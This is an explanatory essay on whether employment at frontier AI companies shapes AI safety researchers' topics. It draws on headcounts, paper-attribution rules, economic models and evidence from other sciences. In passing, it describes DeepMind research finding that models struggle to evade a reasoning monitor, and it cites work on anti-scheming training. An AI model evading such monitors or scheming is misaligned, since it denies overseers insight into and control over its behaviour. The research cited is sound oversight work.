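# Does working for an AI company change what AI safety researchers study?

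## The three groups of researchers and how papers are assigned to them

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through malfunction, or by pursuing goals nobody meant to give them. It includes experiments on today's language models, mathematical work on systems that do not exist yet, and proposals for laws and company rules. Some researchers work at the companies that build and sell the most capable models, some are professors or doctoral students, and many others work at small nonprofits or live on fellowships and grants.

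AI companies have models to test and products to sell, which may lead their safety staff to test models and leave abstract theory, or the regulation of companies, to people elsewhere. But people also choose their employers, and someone who joins a company to run experiments on large models may already have wanted to do so. The question is therefore whether a researcher's topic is predicted by their employer rather than by their training, interests or demographic background, and whether taking the job changes what they study.

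Frontier developers ("the companies") train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A lab-employed researcher works mainly for a frontier developer. An academic researcher works or studies mainly at a university. An independent researcher does safety research outside both, in a nonprofit, on a fellowship or on a personal grant. "Independent" refers only to the employer, since a person on a grant may depend heavily on one funder.

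### What they study

Empirical work on frontier models means experiments that test, train, interpret or attack large trained models. For example, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A second system can monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intent. The researchers found that models struggle to evade such a monitor when the task is hard enough that they need to write the reasoning down.

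Theory is conceptual or mathematical work on advanced AI that needs no experiments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving worked out rules for two AI systems to argue over a claim before a weaker judge, and analysed mathematically when the honest side can win. Theory also includes agent foundations, the study of what it means for an idealised agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make choices. AI companies also do theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, lists Brown-Cohen under Google DeepMind.

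Governance research is work on laws, institutions, company policies and international arrangements for AI. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI reports that its researchers developed frameworks for outside reviewers to check whether frontier developers keep their published safety commitments (GovAI, 2026).

A comparison of topics depends heavily on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, trained a classifier to pick out safety papers from a large body of AI articles. Under its definition, public-policy research is less likely to count, and so are papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. Arb Research leaves out policy and strategy altogether. Comparing employers on collections like these therefore excludes most governance research and some theory, which are the topics the companies might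 neglect.

### How many people

By one estimate from September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents (part-time workers count as fractions) did technical safety work and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same estimator gave figures of 300 and 100 for 2022. The 2025 numbers come from lists of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The estimator found the organisations partly with an AI search tool, then visited their websites and guessed at staff numbers.

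Grouping the technical list by employer gives a rough picture:

- about 90 people at four companies (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5)
- about 130 in university groups
- 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body
- some 350 in nonprofits, fellowship programmes and startups

By this count, lab-employed researchers make up about 15 per cent of the technical field, which is probably an underestimate. The compiler counted only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and readers objected that the company figures looked small.

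A looser definition of safety researcher makes the companies' share of the field much larger. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted the people focused on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The news digest behind Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's figure as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 staff, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Nobody has published what counted as a safety role, so the figure may include content moderators or policy staff. Using 373 instead of 90 raises the companies' share of the technical field to about 40 per cent. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour after their main training, which is the job of post-training teams at most labs. Whether to count that work as safety research or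 product development is a judgement call.

These numbers are all small compared with the companies' total research staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that there are about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies.

The lists of organisations leave out many researchers, and the gaps are probably uneven across the three groups. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia said that many people there do safety research without belonging to a self-described safety organisation. The commenter also thought the lists were likely to omit Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" centres. The non-technical list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic or xAI. Most fellows are missing too, though research fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete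 them in 2026, which is more than the total count for the field. The lists also overcount in places. The technical list includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, and an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant governance questions.

The lists can hardly show which employers go with which topics, because the compiler gave each organisation a single topic. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and all 30 at Google DeepMind as "miscellaneous". The only hint of a link is that the active groups under agent foundations or theory have only about 12 people in total, all at small organisations outside the companies and universities. But a theorist at Google DeepMind would have been counted as "miscellaneous" too.

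### People who fit no group cleanly

Some professors also work for a company. Arb Research names Boaz Barak and Zico Kolter under OpenAI and Roger Grosse under Anthropic, and all three have held professorships, at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Toronto. Labels can also go out of date quickly. The 2025 headcount lists Dawn Song as the head of a university group of five, but in July 2026 she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) as a vice president at Meta. That statement, by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Researchers outside the companies can hold several posts too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of evidence on AI risks, lists Yoshua Bengio under a university, the research organisation LawZero and the Mila institute.

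Fellows are even harder to assign to a group. MATS, one of the largest fellowship programmes, gives people 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research with a mentor, after which they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The fellow and the mentor develop the research direction together. Some mentors are company staff, so a fellow who is an independent researcher by employment may be working on a topic that came from inside a frontier developer. The topic may also have come from the programme. For its Winter 2025 cohort of about 80 fellows and 40 mentors, MATS deliberately cut the share of interpretability projects and raised the share on evaluations and on the oversight and control of AI systems. Researchers on short company placements are also hard to classify. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes an Anthropic Residency that pays established technical leaders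 for six weeks to six months of research, which is too short for Anthropic to ordinarily count as their main employer.

Government institutes are neither companies nor universities, and their staff are not typical grant-funded researchers. The UK AI Security Institute alone accounts for 50 people in the technical count and 25 in the non-technical one, so grouping it with the independents would noticeably change what "independent" research looks like. It is better to keep it separate wherever the data allow. Startups such as Goodfire, which does interpretability research, are also hard to classify because they are companies but not frontier developers.

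Some studies don't need these distinctions and drop them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended a collection of safety papers with work from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors. The list includes Anthropic, DeepMind, a Berkeley research centre, GovAI and the UK institute. Combining them is reasonable for describing safety research as a whole, but a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's topics differ from Berkeley's would have to sort the papers by organization.

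### Four explanations for a difference in topics

If company papers turn out to be mostly experiments and university papers a more even mixture, at least four things could explain the pattern. Employers may hire and attract people who already study the topics they want (sorting). They may also change what people study after hiring them (direction). Researchers with the same interests may end up on different topics because only some of them can get the models, computing power or funding that a topic requires (unequal access to models and money). Finally, what a group publishes may differ from what it studies, so papers could differ even where the work did not (the publication filter).

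The four explanations lead to different predictions. If sorting explains the whole gap, a researcher who moves from a university to a company should keep the same topic. If direction or unequal access explains it, the topic should shift after the move. Under unequal access, outsiders who receive the same models and money without changing jobs should also shift topics. If the publication filter explains the gap, people inside the companies should be working on things that are never published.

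AI companies do not always have better access to what researchers need. Interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that industry has strong research talent and large-scale data on how people use deployed models, though some worried about the influence of commercial incentives on the field. They also said that nonprofits and companies lack formal ethics review, which makes research with human participants harder there. Universities have review boards for this purpose. These are interviewees' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that academic researchers may have an advantage in research with human participants, for reasons that have little to do with their research preferences.

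### Assigning a paper to an employer

Most of the available evidence consists of papers with several authors, so a study needs an attribution rule for deciding which institution each paper belongs to. The choice of rule can change the study's results.

Whether a paper counts as a company paper can depend on the rule used. Suppose a paper has ten authors, four of them at OpenAI, and its first author works at a nonprofit. Under a first-author rule, it is not a company paper. Under fractional counting, which gives each institution a share equal to its share of the authors, it is 0.4 of a company paper. Bengio and colleagues label a source in their reference list as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work at one. The example paper would not get this label unless OpenAI published it. If one company author is enough, it is a company paper.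 Mila (2026) used this last kind of rule when it announced 82 papers at the main ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, each with at least one Mila author.

A second paper, with a first author at OpenAI and nine co-authors at universities, shows that the rules cannot simply be ranked from strict to lenient.

| Attribution rule | Four of ten authors at OpenAI, first author at a nonprofit | First author at OpenAI, nine co-authors at universities |
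|---|---|---|
| First author | Not a company paper | Company paper |
| Fractional counting | 0.4 of a company paper | 0.1 of a company paper |
| More than half the authors, or published by a for-profit AI company | Not industry, unless OpenAI published it | Not industry, unless OpenAI published it |
| Any affiliation | Company paper | Company paper |

Authors with two employers and authors at startups make papers harder to assign. If one of the four OpenAI authors in the first paper is also a professor, and the study splits that person's tenth between the two employers, OpenAI's share falls from 0.4 to 0.35. If two of the other six authors work at an AI startup, six of the ten work at for-profit AI companies, and the more-than-half rule makes it an industry paper even though OpenAI's part in it has not changed.

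Arb Research lists *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* among OpenAI's outputs, though its first author, Bronson Schoen, worked at Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, while a senior author, often listed last, may have proposed the topic. Assigning papers by first author may therefore credit the wrong person when the question is who chooses topics. Fellowships also complicate assignment, since at least one count of conference papers treats a fellowship as a paper's host even when only the acknowledgements mention it.

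The rule for assigning joint papers can change the gap between groups even when the research stays the same. Suppose company staff write 40 papers alone, all experimental, and nonprofit staff write 60 alone, 30 of them experimental. The two groups also write 20 papers together, all experimental and all with a nonprofit first author, because the nonprofit researchers wanted access to the company's models. Under the first-author rule, the nonprofits have 80 papers, of which 50, or 62.5 per cent, are experimental. If any company affiliation makes a paper a company paper, the nonprofits have only their own 60, and their experimental share drops to 50 per cent. The companies' share is 100 per cent under both rules, so the gap grows from 37.5 to 50 percentage points.

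## How employers could shape topics: economic models and evidence from other sciences

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents a mathematical model of why two scientists with the same skills might end up on different topics at a company and at a university. In the model, which was built with drug development in mind, the whole difference comes from who decides what the scientist works on.

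### A model in which companies pay for control

In the model, a line of research is a chain of k stages. Each stage refines the idea from the stage before, and a product worth V appears only if all k succeed. At every stage a scientist can take one of two routes. The "practical" strategy moves the idea to the next stage with probability p. The "alternative" strategy does nothing for the idea, though the scientist may find it more interesting or better for her reputation. Three more quantities describe the scientist:

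- R is what she could earn in another profession.
- α is the probability that she will turn out to prefer the practical strategy.
- z is what it costs her, in money, to follow the strategy she likes less.

In this model, a university commits to letting a scientist choose her research strategy. She never has to do work she dislikes, so she accepts a wage of R, but she chooses the practical strategy only a fraction α of the time. A company cannot make that commitment, and its manager always picks the practical strategy. The scientist knows this when she signs and expects to dislike her assignment with probability 1 − α, so she asks for R + (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay she needs for work she dislikes.

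At the last stage, with one scientist at work, the expected payoffs are:

- company: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- university: αpV − R

The company does better than the university when (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pV > z. Suppose R = 20, z = 100 and α = 0.5. The university pays 20 and the company pays 70. If pV is 200, the company nets 130 and the university nets 80. If pV is 60, the company loses 10 and the university still nets 10.

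The same comparison applies at earlier stages, but there the prize is the value of reaching the next stage, which is smaller than V because later stages may fail. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that is worth $10 billion if all ten stages succeed. At the last stage, wages hardly matter next to the prize, and it is most important that everyone works on the drug. If a success at the first stage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading through the other nine, it is worth about $10 million. It may then be better to pay an academic $100,000 than a company scientist $200,000, even if some academics work on something else. Early work therefore belongs in universities and late work in companies, never the reverse.

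The model implies that the same person should earn more at a company than in academia, which economists can check using AI researchers who change employer. It also implies that company scientists all work on the practical strategy, while academics do so only when they like it.

In a second version of the model, the difference in topics is sharper because the alternative strategy sometimes opens up entirely new lines of research. These are so many stages from any payoff that they are not worth starting at company wages, so the manager still puts everyone on the practical strategy. An idea should therefore lead to more varied research in universities than in companies. The paper's supporting evidence is thin. It comes from a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core business, and Aghion and colleagues call it suggestive. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later applied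 the model to mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, and predicted that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that end in patents.

Real companies leave their scientists some freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. To allow for this, they assume that a manager must spend effort to learn which strategy is practical, and that a manager who hasn't learned this lets the scientist choose. The effort is worth more when the payoff is near, so in the model managers control scientists more closely and pay them more as a project approaches the market. An AI company that behaved this way would leave its theorists fairly free and closely steer the people whose results go into the next model release.

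The model shows how employers could direct scientists' research, but it cannot show that they do, because its assumptions rule out sorting by topic. Neither the scientist nor her employer knows which strategy she will prefer until she has studied the idea, so employers cannot hire based on that preference. Employers in AI safety often can, since an applicant's papers or fellowship project show what she likes to work on.

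Scientists in the model also cannot be self-employed, so it leaves out independent researchers. A grant that lets the researcher choose the topic resembles the model's university job, and a grant for a specified topic resembles its company job.

V is harder to interpret in safety research. A test that lets a company release a model sooner, or that reassures a regulator, has obvious value to the company, so experiments on its own models look like the practical strategy. Governance research that recommends tighter rules for the company may have negative value to it. The economic model doesn't account for such work, because its alternative strategy can at worst waste the scientist's time.

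Managers in the economic model get the research they want by buying laboratory equipment that suits only one kind of experiment. An AI company could steer its researchers in the same way, without giving orders, through the computing power and unreleased models it provides. It would then be hard to separate the effect of company direction from the effect of unequal access, because the company would be using access to direct the research.

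### Scientists who already prefer company work

The wage premium in the model is based on Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). A simple comparison of salaries would mislead because abler scientists may get both better pay and more freedom, as Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Stern therefore compared job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship and found 66 with more than one offer, 164 offers in all. He recorded whether each employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the new hire could continue their existing projects.

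Across all the offers, those with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, science-oriented employers offered about 20 per cent less. The result was similar when he excluded academic jobs.

This evidence supports the model's premise that scientists give up money for freedom, though some may want publications only as a credential for the next job. It does not show who takes which job, because that depends on how much scientists' preferences differ. Aghion and colleagues concede that Stern's method covers only scientists willing to consider both kinds of employer. Others might refuse a company job at any wage.

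Scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from companies that differed only in how far they allowed publishing. Some wanted a large premium to give it up, a significant share cared little, and a few seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A secretive company can avoid paying much extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it may get weaker scientists, because the abler ones cared more about publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a larger survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates about to look for work, also found some who would not give up publishing.

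Economists use "taste for science" to mean a preference for independence, publishing, recognition from peers and basic research. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, measured it in more than 400 science and engineering doctoral students. Those who preferred a career in industry had a weaker taste for science. They cared more about salary and access to resources and were more interested in work close to finished products.

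In a preliminary draft, *Academia or Industry?*, Roach and Sauermann (2024) followed more than 3,000 doctoral graduates from graduate school into their first full-time jobs to see whether they acted on the preferences they had stated as students. Those preferences, not ability, explained who went into industry and who got a tenure-track post. This is evidence against the idea that industry gets the people universities turn down.

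Job offers alone do not seem to change many minds either. Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025), in *Matching or Clashing*, surveyed 469 scientists in Germany and checked their careers three and a half years later. The best predictor of a move to industry was having intended to leave academia. An offer made the move more likely for people who already intended to leave. People who had an offer but did not intend to leave were the least likely to move, even compared with those who had no offer.

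These studies make a good case that scientists sort themselves between sectors, but they track jobs rather than research topics. A student who prefers industry for its salary and equipment may have no firm view on whether to study interpretability or theory. She would then have a low z in the model, so a company could change her topic for very little extra pay. Sorting by temperament therefore makes it cheaper for companies to direct research, because they could attract people who care little about independence and then choose their topics. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) model both sides of the market, with scientists who differ in ability and preference and sectors that combine basic and applied work differently. Their model also concerns careers and earnings, so it leaves open how much topics change after hiring.

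### Two fields that look the same

Comparing the topics of company and outside researchers cannot establish whether working for a company changes what they study, as a hypothetical field of 200 safety researchers shows. Companies employ 50 of them in both of the following cases.

In Case A, 105 of the 200 prefer experiments. The companies hire 45 of these and 5 people with other interests. Nobody changes topic.

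In Case B, only 80 of the 200 researchers prefer experiments. The companies hire 50 people in the same proportion, 20 who prefer experiments and 30 who don't, and then move 25 of the 30 to experiments.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer experiments before any hiring | 105 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Company hires who did experiments before joining | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Hires whom the companies move to experiments | 0 | 25 |
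| Company researchers who now do experiments | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Other researchers who now do experiments | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

Looking only at current work would give 90 per cent against 40 per cent in both cases, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to look at what the hires did before they joined.

In Case A, the companies have no effect on how many people in the field study each topic, and if they closed their safety teams, the same 105 people would still want to run experiments. In Case B, 25 people who would otherwise do theory, governance or something else are running experiments because of their employer.

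Real fields probably lie in between. If 35 of the 50 hires had done experiments before joining and the companies moved another 10 into them, 90 per cent of researchers inside and 40 per cent outside would again do experiments. Sorting would account for 30 of the 50 percentage points and direction for 20.

Comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company also requires a comparison group, because researchers change topics for reasons unrelated to their employer. For instance, many may have taken up experiments once large language models became widely available, wherever they worked. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change among similar researchers who did not move. If the experimental share of the hires' work rose by 50 percentage points, and that of similar researchers who did not move rose by 15 over the same years, the estimated effect of the employer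 would be 35 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same pace without the move, which may be false if people move to companies just as their interests are changing.

### Medicine

Health researchers have looked directly for company influence on topics, though mostly among academics who take company money rather than company employees. Alice Fabbri led a scoping review, which maps existing research without pooling it into a single estimate. The University of Sydney (2018) reported that 19 of the 36 articles reviewed showed industry favouring questions about products, processes or activities that companies could sell. Lisa Bero, who worked on the review, told a workshop that sponsors' agendas rarely aligned with public health, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

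Seven of the 36 studies used companies' internal records and, according to *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology*, uncovered tactics for shifting whole areas of research towards topics that suited the companies' legal and policy positions. These records are the best evidence in this literature that companies deliberately directed research. Most of AI companies' internal planning documents are not public, so outsiders cannot do similar studies of AI safety research.

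In ten other studies, which used questionnaires and interviews, researchers generally knew that sponsorship could influence their aims. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* objects that people may not notice what influences them. A safety researcher who sincerely reports that her employer never told her what to study could likewise be overlooking its influence. The same article cites work on both sides of whether commercial ties skew academic agendas at all.

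Fabbri and colleagues studied projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40 per cent concerned lack of physical activity and 10 per cent concerned highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The figures fit the suspicion that food companies prefer to discuss exercise. But they cover a single point in time, and the companies could have produced them by funding scientists who already studied exercise.

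The same article describes a subtler kind of narrowing. An overview of clinical trials from 2006 found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Few compared it with a competitor's product. A list of topics would not reveal this, since an independent trial of the same drug would get the same label. The equivalent in AI safety would be a company that tests its own models for dangerous behaviour without comparing them with rival models or safety methods. Its papers and a university's could both count as empirical work on frontier models but address different questions.

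### Plant science and local universities

Company money seems to have made academic plant scientists more adventurous. The sociologist James Evans studied researchers working on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a mustard relative that plant biologists use as a standard test species. He combined fieldwork with data on every article that mentioned the plant. AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, which summarizes a 2006 version of the work, reports strong support for the hypothesis that industry pushes academic scientists towards exploration and away from confirming what others have found. It reports more modest support for the hypothesis that government funding does the opposite.

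Evans attributed this to companies' indifference to theory, which leaves scientists free to try unusual ideas that may not fit an existing framework. "Governments reward replication; companies enable novelty," he said in *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), a University of Chicago release. He also worried that deep theoretical understanding would suffer if government support shrank too far.

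Evans's finding seems to conflict with the prediction of Aghion and colleagues that companies develop ideas along narrow lines. Both can be true, because Evans studied academics with industry ties, who kept their university jobs and much of their freedom, while the model concerns employees. Evans also uses "theory" to mean the explanatory frameworks that experiments refine, not a separate activity like agent foundations. The mechanism might still carry over to AI safety. If AI companies don't care whether an experiment tests a general account of how models form goals, academics who work with them may produce more surprising findings and fewer explanations. Adventurous scientists may also seek out company money, which would explain part of the link Evans found.

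Two studies deal with that problem better by looking at scientists whom a company's decision affected because of where they worked, not because they had sought the company out. *How Local Industry R&D Shapes Academic Research* (Sohn, 2021) uses the plant-biotechnology boom of the 1980s, when established agricultural companies took up genetic engineering. Their research headquarters were already in place, so they had not chosen the locations for biotechnology. After a company entered the field, universities within 50 miles of its headquarters produced about 28.5 per cent more industry-relevant research than similar universities elsewhere, and the effect was stronger for major cash crops.

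*How Does Industry Shape Academic Science?* (Xia, 2024) used a difference-in-differences design to compare university scientists from many fields in counties that won a large company's new plant with those in counties that narrowly lost. The counties came from a trade magazine that reports the winners and runners-up. The study used publications from 1990 to 2020 and included only scientists who were there before the plant came. After the decision, scientists in the winning counties wrote on average 19.7 per cent more papers relevant to the company, without publishing fewer papers overall or getting fewer citations. The effect appeared only for companies that funded research or employed highly skilled staff, as every frontier developer does.

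These are the strongest designs in this literature, and they show that companies can change what scientists study. But the scientists were not employees, and an employer has more authority than a nearby company, so a job could have a larger effect. The size of the measured effect is still useful for comparison. If 40 per cent of a group's papers were relevant to a company, a 19.7 per cent increase with the total unchanged would raise the share to about 48 per cent. That is far below the 90 per cent in the made-up field, so a gap that large would need either much stronger direction or a good deal of sorting.

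Sohn and Xia disagree on why topics change. Sohn's evidence points to local funding, which she estimated from joint papers between universities and companies. Xia found that the shift remained after excluding every scientist who had worked with the company or taken its money. The shift began when the company announced its decision, on average two years before the plant opened. Expansions of existing plants had no such effect. Xia concludes that scientists were mainly paying attention to future opportunities.

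If the same happens in AI safety, the test that separates Case A from Case B will miss some of the companies' influence. Suppose a doctoral student drops theory for interpretability because AI companies are hiring interpretability researchers. When a company hires her two years later, her record will show that she was already doing the work it wanted. She would count as an example of sorting, even though the prospect of the job changed her topic.

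## Industry's share of AI research and the narrowing of topics

The suspicion that companies shape what AI researchers study comes mostly from studies of AI research as a whole, of which safety is a small part. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a widely cited one in *Science* in 2023. Its main finding was that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, data and skilled people that modern AI research needs, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, the research group where two of them worked.

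### Companies' share of people, models and papers

In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, puts the share at a peak of 77 per cent in 2022 and at 65 per cent in 2024. Between those two years, the number of graduates who went to companies rose slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number who went to universities rose from 79 to 145.

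The gap in computing power is wider. According to the *Science* article, industry's image-recognition models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as universities' models. Academic demand for AI chips on Canada's national computing service had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the service could meet only a fifth of it. Industry built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Industry also dominates Stanford HAI's latest count, which uses a broader list. Of the 95 notable models counted for 2025, companies alone built 87 and universities alone built one.

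Companies write a much smaller share of the papers, though estimates vary with the attribution rule and the papers counted. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one industry co-author grew from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Stanford HAI, which also covers journals and less selective conferences, credits industry with 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and universities with 68.1 per cent. A count by Färber and Tampakis, cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), found 72,000 papers by universities alone, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 by companies alone, so only about 7 per cent had a company author.

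Company papers have also become rarer among the most cited AI publications, falling from 19 of the top 100 for 2022 to 6 of the top 100 for 2024. Over the same period, companies stopped disclosing the size and training code of several of their largest models. Both changes are consistent with companies restricting more of what they publish, although the 2024 list may change as its papers gather citations.

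### Measuring how varied a field is

Companies could come to dominate a field without changing what anyone studies, so Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at the topics themselves. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before or without peer review. They then picked out the AI papers, including papers in other fields that used AI terms unusually often, and took the authors' institutions from a Microsoft database.

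Klinger and colleagues identified topics with software that links words occurring in the same abstracts and treats each cluster of linked words as a topic. One cluster contained "law", "society", "legal", "ethical" and "stakeholders", and another contained "GPU", "TensorFlow" and "CPU". The software found 750 topics, and the researchers dropped 193 that were too generic or too short to interpret. The software also gave every paper a mix of topics, so a paper could be mostly about medical scans and partly about privacy.

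They then needed a number for how varied a collection of papers is. One of the indices they used, the Rao–Stirling index, is

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers. The sum runs over all pairs of different topics and counts each pair in both orders.

They also used two other kinds of index. Balance indices, such as Shannon entropy, measure only how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman's index adds up the distances between topics, regardless of how many papers each topic has. To illustrate the difference, suppose image recognition is close to object tracking (distance 0.2) and far from theorem proving (distance 0.8).

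| Papers in the collection | Entropy (bits) | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half image recognition, half object tracking | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Half image recognition, half theorem proving | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 90% image recognition, 10% theorem proving | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

The Rao–Stirling index includes both how different the topics are and how many people work on each. Entropy leaves out the differences between topics, so it doesn't reflect that theorem proving is further from image recognition than object tracking is. Weitzman's index leaves out the number of people, so it doesn't reflect that hardly anyone in the third collection does theorem proving.

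On the balance and Rao–Stirling indices, AI research became much more varied after 2012, but the increase stopped in 2017. Weitzman's index mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different method of finding AI papers, with a different topic model, and with the same number of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and plateau, with a decline in some versions. "Narrowing" is a strong word for this, since the field widened for about five years and then mostly stayed that wide.

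The indices also depend on shares, which can mislead when a field is growing. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 and its theorists from 100 to 300, theory's share falls from 10 to 3 per cent. A balance index would drop, even though three times as many people now work on theory. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas a growing community explores. They add that some variety may be worthless, for example if it comes from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

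### What companies publish

Klinger and colleagues next compared random samples of 1,000 papers with at least one company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger collection tends to cover more topics. They drew 30 pairs of samples for each comparison, and the company papers were less varied on every version of every index.

The result is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each over 2018 to 2020, companies scored lower in all 12 estimates that used the balance and Rao–Stirling indices, after adjusting for the number of papers and the year. But the gap was more than twice its standard error, roughly the usual test for ruling out chance, in only three of them. On Weitzman's index, companies scored higher in half the estimates.

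MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, along with Google and Microsoft, had some of the least varied AI research for their size and type, while some smaller universities in other countries covered a broader range. The margins of error are wide, but the same four universities are among the five that write the most AI papers with companies. Company partners may narrow a university's research, or companies may seek out universities that already do the kind of work they want.

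Companies wrote more than their share about recommendation systems, advertising, language, computer vision and the hardware for training large models. Academics wrote more than their share about medical scans, epidemics, older search methods, and law and ethics. Less predictably, academics also specialised in self-driving cars, and companies in adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

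The comparison counts any paper with a company author as company research, but 60 per cent of those papers also had an author at a university or other educational institution. It therefore matters whether these joint papers are more like company papers or university papers.

### Joint papers

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 into those written only by academics, only by industry researchers, and by both. They scored a paper as more novel if it cited an unusual combination of work. On their main measure, the median academic paper in 2020 was 2.8 times as novel as the median industry paper. But industry papers published in 2015 were about 74 per cent more likely than academic ones to be among the most cited tenth of their year.

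Joint teams were cited most, though that lead disappeared when Liang and colleagues controlled for team size and field. Joint papers were no more novel than industry papers. Collaboration seems to bring academics more readers without making company research more unusual. The differences between purely academic and purely industry teams remained after controls for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, which rules out some simple explanations, such as companies employing more senior people. Sorting could still explain the differences, since two equally senior researchers in the same subfield may differ in how much they like unusual ideas.

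Novelty here is also distinct from topic, since two researchers could both study adversarial attacks while one cites the standard papers and the other draws on biology.

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, asked whether academics had adopted industry's habits as well as its topics. The study covered about 9,250 papers with public code in computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems (an older kind of AI built from hand-written rules). About 80 per cent came from academic teams, 15 per cent from mixed teams and 5 per cent from industry. Houssard found that academic papers were more varied in all four areas, measuring variety by entropy and averaging over 1,000 random samples to correct for the different group sizes. Papers with at least one industry author combined topics in more conventional ways, and mixed teams resembled industry teams when analysed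 separately.

In the sample, 23.2 per cent of academic papers were later published in full in a journal or similar venue, compared with 14.3 per cent of mixed papers and 4.7 per cent of industry papers. Industry teams documented their code better, and projects with an industry author had an average of 29 people writing the code, compared with 17 for academic projects. Houssard concluded that any convergence happens through mixed teams, while purely academic teams keep their own habits.

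Houssard takes these results to mean that a single industry author pulls a team towards industry's interests. But academics who want to study language models at scale have good reason to look for a company partner. Mixed teams would then resemble industry because of who joined them, even if nobody had changed topic. Comparing the same academics' papers with and without a company co-author would help to distinguish these explanations.

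Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that papers with both academic and company authors differ little in content from papers with no company author. They collected all 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, and found 1,919 joint papers. Since about 2012, roughly 80 per cent of the joint papers have had an academic as first author. They then trained a language model to tell the two kinds of paper apart from their abstracts. Tested on equal numbers of each, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for random guessing.

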